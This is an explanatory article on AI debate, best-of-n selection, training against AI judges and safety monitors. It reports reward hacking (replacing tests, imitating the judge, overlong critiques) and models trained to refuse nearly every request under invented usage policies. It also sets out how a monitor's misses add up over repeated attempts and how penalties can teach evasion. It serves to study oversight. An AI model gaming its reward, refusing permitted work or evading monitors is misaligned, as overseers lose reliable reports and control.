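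Averaging scores over many critiques can make a wrong solution much less likely to outscore a correct one. Suppose that a correct solution scores 0.6 on average over all possible critiques and a wrong one scores 0.5, and that each score varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.2. If scores are normally distributed, the wrong solution scores higher 36% of the time with one critique each, 13% with ten, and under 1% with 50. No critique has to be especially good, provided that critiques lower the scores of wrong solutions more on average than those of correct ones.

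If the wrong solution has the higher average score, averaging over 50 critiques makes the wrong choice almost certain, much as a majority vote can entrench an error that most judges share. Averaging over critiques can still do more than asking the judge the same question repeatedly, because each critique draws attention to a different part of the solution. A judge that makes the same error every time it reads a program without a critique may avoid it when a critique mentions the faulty line.

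### A parallel with voting

Researchers have had a similar dispute about *multi-agent debate*, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually with no judge. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that a majority vote without discussion accounts for most of the improvement attributed to debate. Averaged over seven sets of questions, voting raised accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.0% to 72.4% for another model.

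The same work models each agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. If an agent has three counts for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, its belief in the correct answer is 60%. It then hears from a peer that is also right 60% of the time and adds one count for the peer's answer. Its belief rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 and falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4, so the average is still 60%. Talking to equally informed peers therefore changes individual beliefs without making the correct answer more likely on average. A vote, however, can cancel out individual mistakes.

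The result depends on peers sharing only their answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a model by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat a majority vote because other agents' responses carry information about the problem. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) combines the two ideas by adding a critique advantage, a tendency for criticism to move agents towards the truth. If the advantage is zero, discussion is neutral, as before. If it is positive, accuracy improves with each round, but the gains shrink because each new message is small relative to what an agent has already counted. The agents' answers also become more alike, which weakens the vote.

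Arcadia's critics seem to have had such an advantage. In its follow-up, debate-like averaging was about 20 points ahead of simple majority voting, so the critiques did more than add votes. The evidence for averaging therefore counts against the need to search for the harshest critique, but not against having a critic.

### The image game with a lone player added

The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues left open whether an opponent was needed. With four revealed pixels instead of six, debate raised accuracy to 85.2%, from 48.2% with random pixels. A single player choosing pixels to support an answer might have done as well. The August 2026 experiment added a comparison with a single player.

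The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge only four. The judge was a small image classifier trained on random sets of four cells. In consultancy, one player sees the whole image and picks the combination of class and four cells that the judge scores highest. The player doesn't have to defend a false class, but will if a false class scores best. In debate, a proposer names a class, and the proposer and critic then choose two cells each. The critic tries to lower the judge's confidence in the proposer's class. There are only 58,905 possible sets of four cells, so a computer could work out perfect play for both sides.

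The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each dataset has ten classes. The researchers also made a "whitened" version of each dataset without the simple statistical differences between classes, leaving only more complex patterns to recognise.

To vary the optimisation pressure, they used *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had proposed as a safer alternative to choosing the option with the highest expected value. A quantilizer starts with an ordinary range of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by how good they look, and picks at random from a top fraction. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), picking from the top tenth causes at most ten times as much expected harm as picking from the whole range, because discarding nine-tenths of the actions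 makes each remaining one ten times as likely to be picked.

Like the top-tenth quantilizer, best-of-10 makes no action more than ten times as likely, but it stays closer to the original distribution overall, with a KL divergence of 1.4 compared with 2.3 (log 10). The tenfold limit is of little use if ordinary actions are already dangerous. It also weakens over repeated choices, since three successive choices from the top tenth can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases where quantilizers do badly.

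In the image experiment, the ordinary actions were all 58,905 sets of four cells, each equally likely. At full pressure, the consultant showed the judge the most convincing set. At lower pressure, it picked a set at random from a larger top fraction and named the class with the highest average score over that fraction. At zero pressure, the fraction included every set, so the consultant named the class that the judge favoured on average and showed the judge a random set.

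### Results with a frozen judge

The table gives the frozen judge's accuracy on one random view, then proposer accuracy, meaning how often the named class was correct. In the debates shown, the players took turns revealing one cell at a time.

| Images | One random view | Average over all views | Consultancy, full pressure | Debate, full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
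| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the consultant's search became stronger, the class it named was correct less and less often on all six datasets. Accuracy fell by a total of 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, the smallest drop, and 22.8 on whitened MNIST, the largest. This clearly illustrates the argument against heavy search, since the judge was fixed and the consultant sought only a high score. With so many views to choose from, the consultant could often find one that made a false class look certain.

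Debate stayed close to its starting point, except for a four-point loss on whitened CIFAR-10. At full pressure it beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points. If the experiment had stopped there, it would have been strong evidence that having an opponent helps.

However, averaging over all views did nearly as well as debate, without an opponent. On MNIST it raised accuracy from the judge's 60.6% to 93.5%. Even at the best level of pressure, debate beat this average by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six datasets. The researchers concluded that the critic mainly kept the proposer away from the rare views that fool the judge. Averaging also protects against those views, because a handful among 58,905 has little influence on the result.

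By contrast, the judge's own accuracy on the cells it saw rose at first on five collections as the consultant searched harder and fell only at high pressure, so moderate selection found more informative cells. On the sixth, MNIST, it kept rising. When each method used its best level of pressure, consultancy gave higher judge accuracy than debate on four of the six collections. A stronger critic made the proposer's class slightly more reliable on most collections but made the revealed cells harder for the judge to read. Measuring only judge accuracy would have missed most of debate's benefit.

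### When the judge learns from selected evidence

The frozen judge had learned from random cells, so it treated cells a player had chosen as if they were random. The researchers therefore trained new judges on the evidence each method produced. At every step, the players searched for their best moves against the current judge, and the judge then learned to predict the true class from the cells they chose. Each method could use 1,296 judge evaluations per image. The consultant compared 1,296 sets of cells, while in the shorter debate the proposer considered 36 pairs and the critic 36 replies to each.

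With a trained judge that also saw the named class, consultancy reached 94.4% on MNIST and 75.5% on whitened FashionMNIST. The shorter debates, in which each side revealed its two cells at once, scored 93.4–94.1% on MNIST and 75.4–76.2% on whitened FashionMNIST, depending on the scoring rule. Debates in which the sides took turns revealing one cell did worse, at about 88–89% on MNIST and 65–68% on whitened FashionMNIST. The researchers found no clear explanation for this.

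On whitened FashionMNIST, consultancy had reached only 50.6% with the frozen judge, so training the judge seems to have recovered about as much of the loss as adding an opponent did. The comparison is imperfect because, in the later experiment, the consultant searched fewer views, and the judge had a different design and saw the named class.

To test whether the judge benefited from knowing which player had revealed each cell, the researchers also kept the same cells but shuffled the record of who chose them. This made little difference for judges that saw the named class. These judges had mostly learned to accept the proposer's class while penalising claims that the cells contradicted.

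Irving and colleagues would object to this test. They kept their judge fixed on purpose, arguing that training it alongside the players assumes knowledge of the truth, which overseers don't have. The image researchers reply that the theory of debate assumes a judge limited only by its computing power, so if debate wins only when the judge makes avoidable errors, the win is not evidence for the theory. Both points are reasonable, but they concern different questions. Trained judges are the better test of why debate works, while frozen judges are closer to the situation of a developer who must use a flawed judge and has few correct answers to train it on.

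Irving and colleagues welcomed the freedom for both sides to name the same answer, but it caused an unexpected problem in one version of the image game. The critic named its class straight after the proposer and often chose the same one, which left neither player any reason to reveal useful cells. When the judge couldn't see the named classes, its accuracy on MNIST fell to about 58%, roughly what it had reached with random cells. The proposer's class was still correct about 94% of the time in the shorter debates. Making the critic name its class only after all the cells were visible largely fixed the problem.

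### When averaging can replace an opponent

Arcadia averaged over critiques, so a critic still had to write them, but searching for the strongest one became unnecessary. The image experiment averaged over random evidence instead and needed no opponent. That works for small pictures because a random handful of cells points to the true class more often than to any other. Random lines from a long book would rarely be enough to answer a question about its plot, and averaging a judge's guesses over many such extracts might only reinforce a misconception.

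The image game also leaves out most of what makes debate attractive. Players cannot lie about a cell or explain why it matters, and the judge cannot follow a chain of reasoning. The researchers added a minimal form of argument by letting players attach a one-bit symbol to every cell they revealed. Judges used the symbols, but accuracy was almost the same without them, apparently because players mostly used them to repeat the class they had already named. This is little evidence about arguments in ordinary language, where a debater can do part of the judge's thinking.

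Searching for the strongest critique should matter most when flaws are hard to find. Suppose only one in 50 critiques identifies the bug in a program, lowering the judge's score from 0.9 to 0.1, and the others leave the score unchanged. The average score is still 0.88, so the program would probably win, but a critic that picks the critique that lowers the score most would expose the bug. Bob makes this kind of choice at every step of the prime-counting example.

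The same search would also find the one critique in 50 that makes a convincing but false objection to a correct program. Whether the search helps therefore depends on how well the judge can tell valid objections from false ones. For the strongest Qwen pairing in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, so trusting the critic probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But a judge that often follows a mistaken critic would be a poor guide for choosing the harshest of 50 critiques.

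## Training runs that optimise a model against an AI judge

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning uses the judge's scores to change the model. In a common method, the model writes a group of answers to one question, perhaps eight, and the judge scores each one. The training program then makes the model slightly more likely to write the answers that scored above the group's average and slightly less likely to write the rest. This repeats on new questions for hundreds or thousands of steps.

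An idealised case shows how these steps compound. Suppose each round runs a best-of-10 search, then trains the model to write each answer exactly as often as the search selected it. The second search would draw from the first round's winners, so two rounds would have the same effect as one search over 100 of the original model's outputs, and six rounds the same effect as a search over a million. If the original model wrote the judge's highest-scoring exploit once in a million attempts, it would write it 63% of the time after six rounds and almost always after seven. A single best-of-10 search would raise the rate only to one in 100,000. Real training takes much smaller steps, but it takes many of them, and the total increase isn't limited to a factor of n.

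During training, the model also needs to find a trick only once. With 100,000 questions and ten attempts at each, a trick that appears in one attempt in a million will turn up about once. Best-of-10 would use it only on that question, but training makes the model more likely to try it on other questions too.

### Tricks that work on every question

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small judges to imitate a larger "gold" judge, gpt-oss-120b, then trained other models to score highly with the small judges. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. When models were trained against judges that scored immediately, the training reward rose but the gold judge's scores eventually fell, as in the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues.

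With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose too. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to answer almost any request by refusing it, inventing a usage policy that banned it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. The gold judge scored these outputs highly even though its instructions included a rule against outputs designed to win high scores. The routine also earned high scores from GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark of creative writing, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A held-out judge therefore offers little protection if it shares the training judge's weakness.

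Testing the judges on a fixed set of outputs would not have predicted this. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge to a fairly similar degree, but training against them produced very different models.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained models on a fifth of their maths problems and found another sign that tricks carry over to new problems. A model rewarded for true answers did much better on the training problems than on new ones, but the gap in reward was much smaller for a model rewarded by a judge. They infer that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving maths problems, perhaps because a judge makes similar errors on every question while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could worsen a model's behaviour on many others.

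### Imperfect judges that still train well

Some flawed judges do little damage, especially if their errors are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results used as its reward. In their main experiment, they reversed all the results for each group of answers with probability p, which made the best answers in a reversed group appear to be the worst.

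A reversed group pushes the model exactly as hard in the wrong direction as an intact group pushes it in the right one. Ignoring some technical details of the training method, the average push is therefore

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

times its normal strength. With a fifth of the groups reversed, the signal is 60% as strong and still points the right way. At one half it disappears. In the experiment, the trained model's score stayed within one percentage point of training on clean results at every error rate tested up to 20%. It was about two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially from 40%. These estimates are rough, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of nearly three points.

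Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, so the model had no consistent error to exploit. They therefore also replaced the tests with AI judges that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The scores below come from running the tests on 90 held-out problems, and a score of 1 would mean passing every test.

| Source of the training reward | Peak score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
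| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Larger judge (Qwen3-30B) | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Smaller judge (Qwen3-4B) | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so training with even the smaller judge improved it a lot. But with that judge, the model's score peaked at step 39 and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. With the larger judge, the score peaked at step 179 and barely fell. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller judge's approvals were more often wrong. Plesner and colleagues did only one training run with each judge, and the judges differ in more than their error rates, so the experiment can't show how accurate a judge needs to be.

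Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded a model for meeting the items on a checklist written for each medical or science question. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models checked the items for which the model had newly gained credit. On medical questions, the share of these items that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

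Even with the better judge, training made the model's answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The checklists mostly rewarded completeness, so AI judges that used them preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. Training against a judge can therefore make answers worse even when the judge applies its instructions accurately.

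### Training debaters before 2026

Researchers trained models to argue before they used debate to train a model that solves problems. Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to defend assigned answers to questions about stories the judge couldn't read. They generated two speeches for the same side, estimated how confident each would make the judge in that side, and trained the model towards the more convincing one. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on people's verdicts.

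Training the debaters raised judge accuracy by four percentage points. Training consultants the same way made them more persuasive, raising the rate at which the judge accepted their answers from 36% to 50%, but didn't make the judge more accurate. Debaters' win rates at different stages of training correlated at 0.98 between the training judge and GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training. The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they learned more tricks that worked only on the training judge.

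Rebuttal probably explains little of the difference between debate and a single consultant. The judge was 75% accurate when shown speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that during training, an opponent may mainly make shallow tactics less rewarding. Their experiment couldn't test whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers, because they assigned the answers in advance.

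### A critic that trains with the proposer

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton tested this directly by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller, frozen model that got 67% of the held-out problems right when it tried them itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new generation of AI might overtake the older model supervising it.

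In the simplest version, the proposer writes a solution and the judge gives eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, a critic comments on the solution before the judge gives its verdicts, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. Six favourable verdicts would therefore give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model plays both roles and learns from both. For comparison, a third version replaces the judge with an answer key.

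After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton intend to use only the proposer's first answer. They use the critic to make the training reward more accurate, so the main test of the method is the proposer's accuracy.

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, the reward rose less, and accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak. Training on true answers reached 77.3%. The critic therefore recovered this share of the gap between the judge and the answer key:

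(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The 45% of the gap is a gain of only about two percentage points. It is also sensitive to the 77.3%, which comes from a single run. If the true figure were 75.85%, the bottom of the estimated range, the same gain would be 66% of the gap. The figure for the judge alone pools three runs, and the figure with a critic pools four. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the difference, because repeated attempts at the same problem are counted as independent.

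They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, and this seems right. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and would probably train past that point. With a critic, doing so would have done little harm, since accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

Some of that stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. The three runs with the judge alone differed only in their random seed, so they don't show how quickly a proposer would hack the judge at the lower learning rate.

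### Tracking the judge's reliability

To see whether the judge was becoming easier to fool, Brown-Cohen and Kenton used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FN be the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and let TN and FP be the numbers of wrong solutions that it rejects and accepts. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

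The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 6 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.69. If the proposer learns to fool the judge into accepting 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.20. The judge's accuracy is still 72%, because most of the solutions are correct.

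The judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. In the runs without a critic, the proposer learned to insert text that imitated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text, another example of one trick spreading across questions.

Two changes that didn't involve a critic made the results worse. Hacking was faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it scored each one separately. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and steepened the decline that followed.

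### A weaker judge needs more help

Brown-Cohen and Kenton then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer quickly hacked the weakened judge. A critique slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. Accuracy was also lowest without a critic and highest with a rebuttal. With a rebuttal, the proposer reached almost the same accuracy under the weakened judge as it did under the standard judge with a critique alone.

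Rebuttals did not help the standard judge in preliminary runs. Judge strength may therefore partly explain why rebuttals helped Arcadia's one-word judge but not the judges of Elasky and colleagues. However, letting Arcadia's judge reason before answering made little difference to its debate results.

### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic can exploit the judge's errors too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favoured longer text. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton restored the balance by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but they let the critic reason privately at any length. They think debate training with current models will probably lead to judge hacking unless some rule restrains the players.

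A drawback of the limit is that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. The limit also didn't make the critic honest. Its default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher when the judge rejected them. It conceded often early in training and rarely later, and much of what it wrote was nitpicking or emphatic assertion. It behaved the same way when it was instructed to attack.

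Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a dishonest critic because they keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Tolerating such a critic is reasonable as long as correct solutions are still rewarded more than wrong ones. But they worry that a critic that focuses on surface tactics, or has too few words, will miss real flaws.

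A further experiment suggests that the critic's knowledge is not the main limit. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that the critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

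Brown-Cohen and Kenton discuss concurrent work in which another team saw a critic hack the judge more severely. The team trained copies of Qwen3-30B on MATH problems, with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as judge. In the longer of its two debate formats, the critic spoke last and learned to call almost every solution wrong. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mostly because it rejected correct solutions.

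The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. This can happen because training compares answers to the same question. Suppose a correct solution scores 0.8 and a wrong one 0.6, and harsh critiques cut these scores to 0.3 and 0.1. The judge now rejects both, but the correct solution still scores above average, so the model learns to prefer it. The training signal disappears only if the critiques lower both solutions to the same score.

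Both debate formats produced proposers that were more accurate than those trained with the weak judge alone, but less accurate than those trained on true answers. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, the methods gave similar results because that judge was almost perfect at the start. The evidence comes from one random seed, and the team spent more effort refining the instructions for debate than for the judge-only version. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. They used harder problems in their own work, which left more to learn.

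### Best-of-n as a forecast of training

Training runs are expensive and sensitive to their settings, so it would help to predict their results from a search over the untrained model's outputs. Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-n search can do this. One objection is that a search over ten outputs uses only about as many samples as a single training step, while real training takes many steps. Arcadia replies that a single step hardly changes how often the proposer wins, while its searches changed the win rate by more than 20 percentage points. The searches also produced judge hacking in some tasks, so they applied enough optimisation pressure to reveal the problem.

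Arcadia also relies on the finding by Gao and colleagues that best-of-n and reinforcement learning follow similar curves, with reinforcement learning going further along them. It therefore expects the direction of change under best-of-n to be more informative than the accuracy reached. It treats success under best-of-n as necessary but not sufficient for successful training, and warns that the comparison is less straightforward with two players.

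The strongest reason for doubt is that best-of-n can't detect a trick that spreads between questions. It will also miss behaviour that the original model almost never produces. Initial behaviour can also make a forecast far too pessimistic. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, it started with much lower accuracy, but training overrode the instruction and its accuracy reached about the usual peak.

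Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tested a simpler forecast, based on how often a model cheats before training. They ran 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes, using automatic rewards instead of an AI judge, and recorded the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that step. The same starting model also reached it at very different times depending on the order of the tasks, the number of attempts at each, and the learning rate.

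Developers can sometimes predict when a model will start cheating during training. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to make this prediction for a larger one in eight new set-ups. The simulator's typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for estimates based on five real runs of each set-up. But it needs some training runs to learn from and a detector that recognises cheating, and a developer whose judge is being fooled may not have such a detector.

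Best-of-n isn't always cheaper than training. At about $500 per question, Arcadia's full procedure would cost about $14,000 for 28 questions, while the team that trained Qwen3-30B estimated that a 100-step run cost about $250. Best-of-n saves money mainly compared with training a frontier model, which most outside researchers can't do.

### Does the critic need training?

Results from the two approaches seem to conflict on whether the critic needs training. In Arcadia's best-of-n experiments, a prompted critic was enough, and searching for its harshest critiques added little. Brown-Cohen and Kenton concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer, because their runs with frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse.

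The frozen-critic runs were preliminary, and Arcadia describes its own result as inconclusive. Both findings could still be correct. They seem most likely to differ because the proposers were under very different amounts of optimisation pressure. Arcadia's proposer wrote its solutions without adapting to the critic, and the search chose among at most 20 of them. In a long training run, the proposer has time to learn which errors a frozen critic tends to miss, so the judge and critic together become one fixed target.

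The critics may also have differed at the start in how often they conceded. Arcadia instructed its critic not to concede, while Brown-Cohen and Kenton's learned to stop conceding through training. If their frozen critics often approved wrong solutions, training may have added the tendency to attack that Arcadia got from a prompt. This explanation would fail if the frozen critics were also told to attack.

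Averaging is a weaker explanation. Arcadia scored each solution using up to 50 critiques, while each solution in the training runs received only one. An untrained critic might be reliable enough on average but not in a single attempt. But training also averages over many updates, and Plesner and colleagues' results suggest it can tolerate a lot of random error.

A direct test of whether the critic has to adapt would train the same proposer, at the same learning rate, against a critic that also learns and against frozen critics instructed to attack. Some frozen-critic runs would use one critique per solution and others the average of many. If accuracy fell in all the frozen-critic runs but held with the learning critic, that would be good evidence that the critic does have to adapt.

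## Selection and training against monitors

A judge usually has to pick the best of several outputs, while a monitor has to find the rare harmful output among many harmless ones. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring can reveal mistakes, unauthorised actions or unapproved strategies, and can then trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. AISI uses a monitor to label rule violations in its own hacking exercises.

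Accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when harm is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of a coding agent's actions is harmful, such as copying the customer database to an outside server. A monitor that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time, while one that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones is right only 99% of the time. About 99% of the second monitor's flags are false alarms, but it is still the better monitor, because the damage comes from harmful actions that get through. False alarms do take up reviewers' time, which limits how sensitive a monitor can be.

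### Many attempts at one monitor

Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful attempts, and its errors on different attempts are independent. The probability that it catches all 100 of 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the probability that at least one gets through is about 63%. With 69 attempts, that probability is about 50%.

The agent's chance of success also depends on what the operator does after a flag. If the operator shuts the agent down after the first flag, the agent succeeds only if its first attempt gets through, a 1% chance. If the operator waits until the tenth flag, the chance is just under 10%. The 63% figure applies when the monitor blocks each flagged attempt but lets the agent carry on.

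Gray Swan, an AI security company, warns in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that agents get chances to cheat many times a day, so even a low rate of cheating adds up. The best model in its test, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. At that rate, 1,000 chances would produce about eight attempts to cheat, and a monitor with a 1% miss rate would have about an 8% chance of missing at least one. The rate in ordinary work may be higher or lower than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

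Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. A monitor that misses half of the harmful attempts on 2% of tasks and catches every attempt on the rest has an average miss rate of 1%. But an agent that makes 100 attempts at one randomly chosen task succeeds only about 2% of the time.

However, an agent that can choose its task may do much better. On the weak 2% of tasks, it gets past this monitor half the time on its first attempt. Repeated attempts help an agent when a monitor's errors are random, but when the errors are systematic, it helps to know where they are or have some way to find out.

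This matters most in *control* settings, where overseers allow for the possibility that the model is working against them. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by researchers at OpenAI, distinguishes control, which aims to detect and stop bad behaviour, from alignment, which aims to make a model behave well. Overseers in control settings can't rely on a miss rate measured on accidental mistakes, because a model trying to get past the monitor would choose its attempts differently.

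### Keeping the least suspicious output

Whether running the least suspicious of n plans makes an agent safer depends on what the agent writes.

Suppose 10% of an agent's plans are harmful, and the monitor gives its lowest score to 90% of harmless plans and 2% of harmful ones. With 20 plans to choose from, at least one will almost certainly have the lowest score. Only about one in 400 plans with that score is harmful, so selecting one of them makes a harmful choice about 40 times less likely than picking a plan at random.

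Now suppose every plan is harmful. The chance that at least one gets the lowest score rises from 2% with one plan to 33% with 20 and 87% with 100. If the operator runs only plans with the lowest score, a larger search makes harm more likely. If the operator runs the least suspicious plan whatever its score, harm is certain however many plans the agent generates, but a larger search makes it less likely that anyone will notice. The discarded plans would expose the agent, since 98% of them look suspicious, compared with about 19% for the first agent.

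Harmless plans in the pool help only if they look less suspicious than the harmful ones. Some legitimate jobs require handling private customer records, so every honest plan for them may raise the monitor's score a little. If 10% of the plans are harmful and only harmful ones ever get the lowest score, a search over 1,000 plans will pick a harmful one at least 86% of the time.

Selecting for low suspicion can also make an agent less useful. A plan that does nothing is hard to object to, so it may be chosen over a plan that completes the task.

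### Using a monitor's flags as a penalty

Developers can also train a model to avoid a monitor's flags, hoping that it will stop misbehaving, but it may instead learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) examines penalties on visible reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. According to the summary of that work in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), these penalties can fail to stop a model from cheating and can lead it to disguise its reasoning. The developer would then be worse off than with no penalty, because the cheating would continue and the monitor would have less evidence of it.

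Wong and colleagues tested which monitors remain effective when a model is trained against them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks with loopholes in the scoring. Exploiting such a loophole is called *reward hacking*.

| Task | What earned reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Passing the tests, plus a little for code that compiles | The model could replace the tests with its own |
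| Patients' questions | Agreeing with a doctor's answer | Half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion |
| Short biographies | Detail, correctness and quality | Detail counted double, and invented facts added detail |

Nobody told the model to cheat or trained it to beforehand. It answered without visible reasoning, so this experiment doesn't repeat Baker's test. Wong and colleagues ran each set-up ten times, with the training questions in a different order each time. On the programming task, they counted a run as a failure if cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones, or if the share of correct answers fell below half of what it was before training.

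Wong and colleagues used two kinds of real monitor: a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, which read each answer, and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The penalty for a flagged answer equalled the reward for a correct one. For comparison, they also simulated monitors with purely random errors by flipping some of the true labels.

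Most runs with the real monitors still ended in cheating. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Before training, the probe was 76% accurate and Qwen3-235B was 86% accurate.

The rewards help explain why random errors did so little damage. On the programming task, a successful cheat earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average reward for cheating is

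3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

When cheating began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of the problems honestly. An honest attempt that compiled therefore earned an average of

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25,

where the last term is the cost of false alarms. Honest work pays better in this case. By the same arithmetic, cheating pays better once the monitor's accuracy falls below about 82%, which fits the finding that less accurate simulated monitors suppressed less cheating.

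This arithmetic also suggests that Qwen3-235B should have outperformed the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy. Before training, Qwen3-235B caught 67% of cheats and flagged only 3.5% of honest answers, so cheating and honest work earned about the same reward. With the simulated monitor, cheating earned about twice as much as honest work. Yet Qwen3-235B did no better, as one would expect if the model being trained was learning which cheats the monitor missed. The comparison with the probe is less clear, because the probe caught only half of the cheats before training.

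### Evasion that carries over to other monitors

Wong and colleagues checked whether answers that got past one monitor also got past others. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell by 43% over the first three runs against it. On the same runs, the accuracy of three held-out monitors fell by 34% (DeepSeek V4 Flash), 33% (Kimi K2.5) and 30% (GLM 5.1). These estimates are rough, with ranges from about 12% to 51%.

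Some of the fall in accuracy may not be due to evasion. A monitor that is better at clearing honest answers than at catching cheats becomes less accurate as cheating becomes more common, even if each cheat is as easy to spot as before. But Kimi caught 87% of cheats before training and DeepSeek caught 84%, so more cheating alone can't explain most of their decline. A developer who used one of these monitors as an independent check would have missed much of the cheating, as the held-out judge did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that stronger or better-instructed monitors might have stayed accurate.

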